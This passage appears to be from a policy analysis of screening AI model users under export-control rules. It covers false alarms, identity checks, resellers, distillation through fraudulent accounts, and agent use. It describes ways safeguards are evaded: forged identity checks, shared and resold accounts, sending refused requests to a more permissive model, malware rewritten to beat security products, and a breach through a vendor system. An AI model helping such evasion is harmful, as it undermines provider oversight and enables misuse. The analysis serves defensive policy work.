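A provider that did its own screening would instead have a problem with false alarms. Suppose its software wrongly flags 2% of harmless users. With 100 million users, that is about 2 million people. At ten minutes each, employees would need about 167 staff-years to clear them. If 1,000 of the users are hostile and the software catches 90% of them, only about one flag in 2,200 is correct. Reviewers would spend around 370 hours for each hostile user they found, and 100 hostile users would still get through.

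For half of the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only one harmless user in about 110,000. Hostile people are just as rare on a campus, so most of an export office's matches are also false, but the office has few enough to check. If it screened 2,000 names a year with the same 2% error rate, it would have 40 false flags to clear, which would take a day.

### Knowing who is at the keyboard

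The professor in the furnace laboratory knows everyone who comes in, but an AI provider sees only a login. The R Street Institute points out that opening an account takes little more than an email address and a registration form that does not ask for nationality. Anthropic and OpenAI check identity documents for some features, but not for every user.

Extending those checks to everyone would turn away many genuine people. Researchers from Clarkson University and the federal General Services Administration, among others, recruited nearly 4,000 volunteers to test five commercial products that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. The worst product wrongly rejected 53.1% of them, give or take 8.2 points, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. One of the two products that performed equally well across demographic groups still rejected 10.5%. At that rate, more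 than 10 million out of 100 million people would fail, though many would presumably pass on another try. These results suggest that the 2% assumed in the arithmetic above is too low.

These rates count genuine people the software rejected, not impostors it accepted. Some evidence on impostors comes from a gray market that sells Chinese customers access to American models. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Uren describes intermediaries who get accounts past phone, payment and identity checks, sometimes with forged documents and sometimes with the help of a real person who will never use the account. In the second case, the face matches the passport, so the check can work perfectly without identifying the eventual user.

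Criminals can also gain access through an honest customer's account. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. Vetting the company more carefully would not have prevented this. Replacing the key every seven days, as Anthropic requires of its Defense Access customers, would have limited the misuse to a week at most, unless the criminals could also steal the new key.

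### Location, ownership and nationality

A provider can use a connection's network address to estimate a user's location, but commercial privacy services let users appear to be in another country. Anthropic found that a bird flu researcher in a region it does not serve had reached Claude through rented servers in the United States and registered with a private email service and an automatically generated username.

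Even a user's true location would not show whether they are a foreign person, and the deemed export rule exists for people whose location and nationality differ. A provider that blocked everyone outside the United States would wrongly admit the Canadian student in Ohio, who is a foreign person, and wrongly block an American on holiday in Toronto, who is not.

A company's location can also hide who owns it. *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google confirmed selling advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The US Defense Department lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military, and Alibaba is contesting its listing. OpenAI said it forbids direct access from inside China but lets some companies with Chinese ownership use its services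 from permitted countries.

Nobody evaded anything in that case. OpenAI's location check worked as designed, and US export rules did not forbid the sales. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude the same subsidiaries. A provider can apply an ownership rule to a few thousand large customers by reading company registers, but would have trouble applying one to every small firm with a credit card.

### Accounts that serve many people

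Under a university's control plan, each person has a named account and sharing a password is a breach, but users of hosted services routinely share accounts, and some sell shared access as a business.

Anthropic traced one account to a reseller that passed along requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-linked laboratory. Even if the provider had checked the account holder's passport, it would have learned nothing about that customer.

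The gray market is cheap as well as large. Uren reports that Chinese users pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers keep prices down by collecting free sign-up credits in bulk, splitting one subscription among several people, and selling records of customers' conversations to companies that train models. If identity checks were a serious obstacle, gray-market access should cost more than a normal subscription. Most buyers are people such as professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, not spies, so a provider would have to find the dangerous ones in a crowd of people who all have something to hide.

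Legitimate software also puts many people behind one account, because a company that builds a model into its product sends its customers' requests through a single API key. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in June that foreign employees might be reaching the two models indirectly, through sales platforms or coding tools. It advised companies to map all such connections, because the provider's user list would not show them.

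People sometimes use a model without knowing it. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters talked with at least 25,000 people, most of whom presumably thought they were talking to humans. If using a model counted as an export, every foreign person among the 25,000 would have received one, though Anthropic had no relationship with any of them.

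### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

The best-documented use of such accounts is distillation, and Anthropic has published the most figures.

| Period | Company accused | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Alibaba | More than 25,000 | 28.8 million |
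| May to July 2026 | Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Over 151 million |

The rows come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Uren, and from *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. The campaign in the last row peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If the 3,500 accounts produced all of them, each account sent an average of about 850 requests that day, far more than a person could type.

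In February's cases, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and technical details of the requests. It also says one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

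Moonshot and DeepSeek later allegedly passed their own chatbot customers' questions to Claude and trained on its replies, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of Anthropic's findings. This is harder to detect than a long list of artificial questions because the requests come from real people who want answers.

Anthropic is an interested party, since it competes with these companies and wants the government to penalize them. But the US government has made similar accusations. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets, and wrote that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Claude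 Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies may have relied partly on what the AI companies told them, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

Uren concludes that the June order would probably have stopped this kind of distillation, but only because it stopped everyone from using the models. In Uren's view, anything short of a full ban would leave enough money in the gray market for resellers to adapt. Uren seems right that lesser measures wouldn't stop distillation altogether, but a provider can still make it slower and more expensive. A company that gets 1 million answers before the provider notices learns less than one that gets 150 million.

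The government's other option is to punish the companies that benefit, as Anthropic has urged, but Uren is doubtful about that too. Reuters reported in June that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to go on the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. American courts can reach a university professor who breaks a control plan, but they mostly can't reach the people who run these accounts.

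### Software that asks the questions

The deemed export rule concerns information that reaches a foreign person, but the immediate user of a model is increasingly an agent, a program that sends its own requests and acts on the answers with little supervision.

The hospital network's security team could set up an agent to check the hospital's software for flaws every night, sending thousands of requests to Mythos 5.2 and posting its findings in the ticket system. All forty team members can read the tickets, including the twelve managers, trainers and help desk staff who have no access to the model. An agent is not a foreign person, so any release presumably happens later, when a foreign colleague opens a ticket containing controlled technology. Anthropic can see the agent's requests but not who reads the tickets.

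The hospital, however, can restrict access to the ticket system just as the laboratory restricts access to the folder with the furnace manual. Agents therefore strengthen the case for making the customer's organization responsible rather than checking the person who opened the account, who may not be present while the agent works.

Attackers use agents as well. Anthropic reports that in most of the cyber operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, AI carried out or coordinated most of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A group with links to Russian intelligence used agents to check whether security products recognized its malware and to rewrite the code until the products no longer did. Testing whether a user is human would not help much, because legitimate customers run agents too.

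### What the recipient does with the answer

A licensed postdoc could break the rules and pass on the contents of a controlled furnace manual, but would remember them imperfectly and need time to teach them. A model's answer is text, which the user can forward in full within seconds.

The R Street Institute objects that nothing in the June order stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and sending the reply to a foreigner. The objection is fair, but it applies to the whole deemed export system, since an American engineer can also email a controlled drawing to Shanghai. The engineer, however, commits a violation by sending it. In the June order, Commerce controlled the model rather than its individual answers, so an American who forwarded an answer with no controlled technology in it would probably have broken no rule, even though the foreigner could not lawfully have asked the model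 the same question.

Some users also disclose a model's answers without meaning to. A professor who buys cheap access from a reseller may not know that the reseller keeps and sells the conversation. On a campus, a colleague would have to copy the professor's files to do the same.

Universities restrict access to knowledge, which makes them at least a partial counterexample to the R Street Institute's argument that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse or a shipment with serial numbers. But universities can do this only because they know the people involved, and a mass-market AI provider doesn't know its users.

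### A breach at a restricted program

Screening is much easier with fewer users, but some weaknesses remain. In April 2026, when Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of organizations, outsiders from a private online forum gained access through the computer system Anthropic reserves for its outside vendors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*.

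One member of the group worked for a contractor and already had some access. Fortune (2026) reported that the group used information from an earlier leak at another company to guess where to find the model. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had been using Mythos regularly since shortly after the release, though apparently not for cyberattacks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment.

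El Paso's auditors saw a similar failure in the door records there. In this breach, a contractor's access apparently extended further than it should have, and a list of approved customers does not cover a company's suppliers. Anthropic runs the servers, so it had a record of what the group was doing. But records help only if someone is looking for the right thing in them, and the public learned of the breach from a reporter, not from an alert.

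### What is easier at scale

Central control gives a provider abilities that no export control office has. A university can't reconstruct what people in its laboratories discussed last month, but Anthropic could search 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had military uses.

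Such a search covers only what the provider keeps, and some business customers pay for an arrangement in which the provider stores no conversations. In May 2026 Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. The platform used a service with this arrangement to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic learned of it because a safety filter blocked a request about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible.

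AI providers can also revoke access faster. A provider can close an account in seconds, while a former employee at UT San Antonio could keep a working door card because of a stalled administrative process. But a banned user can return under a new identity, which a professor who loses access to a laboratory can't do. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life science platform, the operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new consumer subscriptions under new identities.

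Limits on capabilities are more promising because the provider can apply them to everyone and check only the people who ask for an exception. In the invented example, suppose only 50,000 of the 100 million users ask for a restricted capability, such as help with writing exploits, and all 1,000 hostile users are among them.

| | Check every user | Check only those who ask |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 100 million | 50,000 |
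| Hostile users caught, at 90% | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless users flagged, at 2% | About 2 million | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.045% | 48% |
| Review time at ten minutes each | 167 staff-years | About eight weeks for one person |

The improvement in the right-hand column comes from screening far fewer harmless people, not from a more accurate check. It depends on hostile users wanting something unusual, which is plausible for someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This is much less true of companies trying to distill a model, because they mostly want what ordinary customers want, such as good programming and clear reasoning.

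Anthropic's biology cases suggest that capability limits do some good. Its filters blocked the bird flu researcher's requests to its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help. But when Claude would refuse a request, the life science platform automatically sent it to another company's more permissive model. One provider's limit does less good if a competitor doesn't have it.

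Automatic review can also find patterns that no single conversation would reveal. One distillation request may look like an ordinary request for help with data analysis, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of accounts, all testing the same skill, do not. Anthropic spotted MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and watched the company redirect almost half of its traffic within 24 hours of a new Claude release. In their advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI tell providers to watch for accounts that reach maximum usage immediately and for subscriptions that handle as much traffic as a large company. They also want model developers and cloud companies to share information, since the operators spread their requests across several services. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already cooperate on this through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to 蕃新聞.

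None of these signals depends on nationality. They would flag an American company copying Claude but not a Chinese student revising for an exam.

### Privacy and discrimination

Complete logs show a provider everything its users ask, which makes them both valuable and intrusive. People ask models about illnesses, debts and divorces, and some customers have legitimate reasons to want no conversations stored, such as a law firm protecting its clients. Anthropic argues that providers need at least basic data retention, along with evidence about accounts and institutions, to offer advanced biology capabilities safely. That argument is persuasive for a small trusted access program, whose members know the terms when they apply. It is a weaker reason to keep everyone's conversations, because most of the work Anthropic found in its 30-day search was ordinary science, even among users linked to institutions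 it already distrusted.

Checking every user's identity creates a privacy risk. A provider would hold passport scans for 100 million people to find perhaps 1,000 of them, and a thief who stole the scans could use them to open fraudulent accounts. GAO found that Login.gov, the government's sign-in service, and a selection of commercial identity checkers had largely put data protection measures in place. By the end of GAO's review, the agency that runs Login.gov had adopted a data protection policy but had not yet shown that the policy was achieving its aims.

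Screening errors would affect some groups more than others. One of the five selfie products tested rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than other participants. A nationality check would add errors for people with several citizenships, expired documents or names with more than one transliteration. Someone on a campus can take a green card to the export office to correct a mistake, but a rejected customer of a mass-market service may have only an automated form. The rules on what an employer may ask a job candidate also do not cover customers.

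Behavior is a fairer basis for suspicion than nationality, but it can also be unfair. Several people in a poor country may share one subscription because they can't afford their own, and a journalist may hide their location for safety. Both would look a little like resellers. A provider can reduce the harm by requiring several signals before it acts, limiting an account before closing it, and having a person read any appeal.

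The agencies advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied model learns less. This makes sense against a company that replaces every banned account within hours, because a ban would alert the company that it had been detected. But a hospital or student that software flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it, so they could not appeal and might act on those answers. A provider that uses this method should at least limit it to accounts that a person has reviewed.
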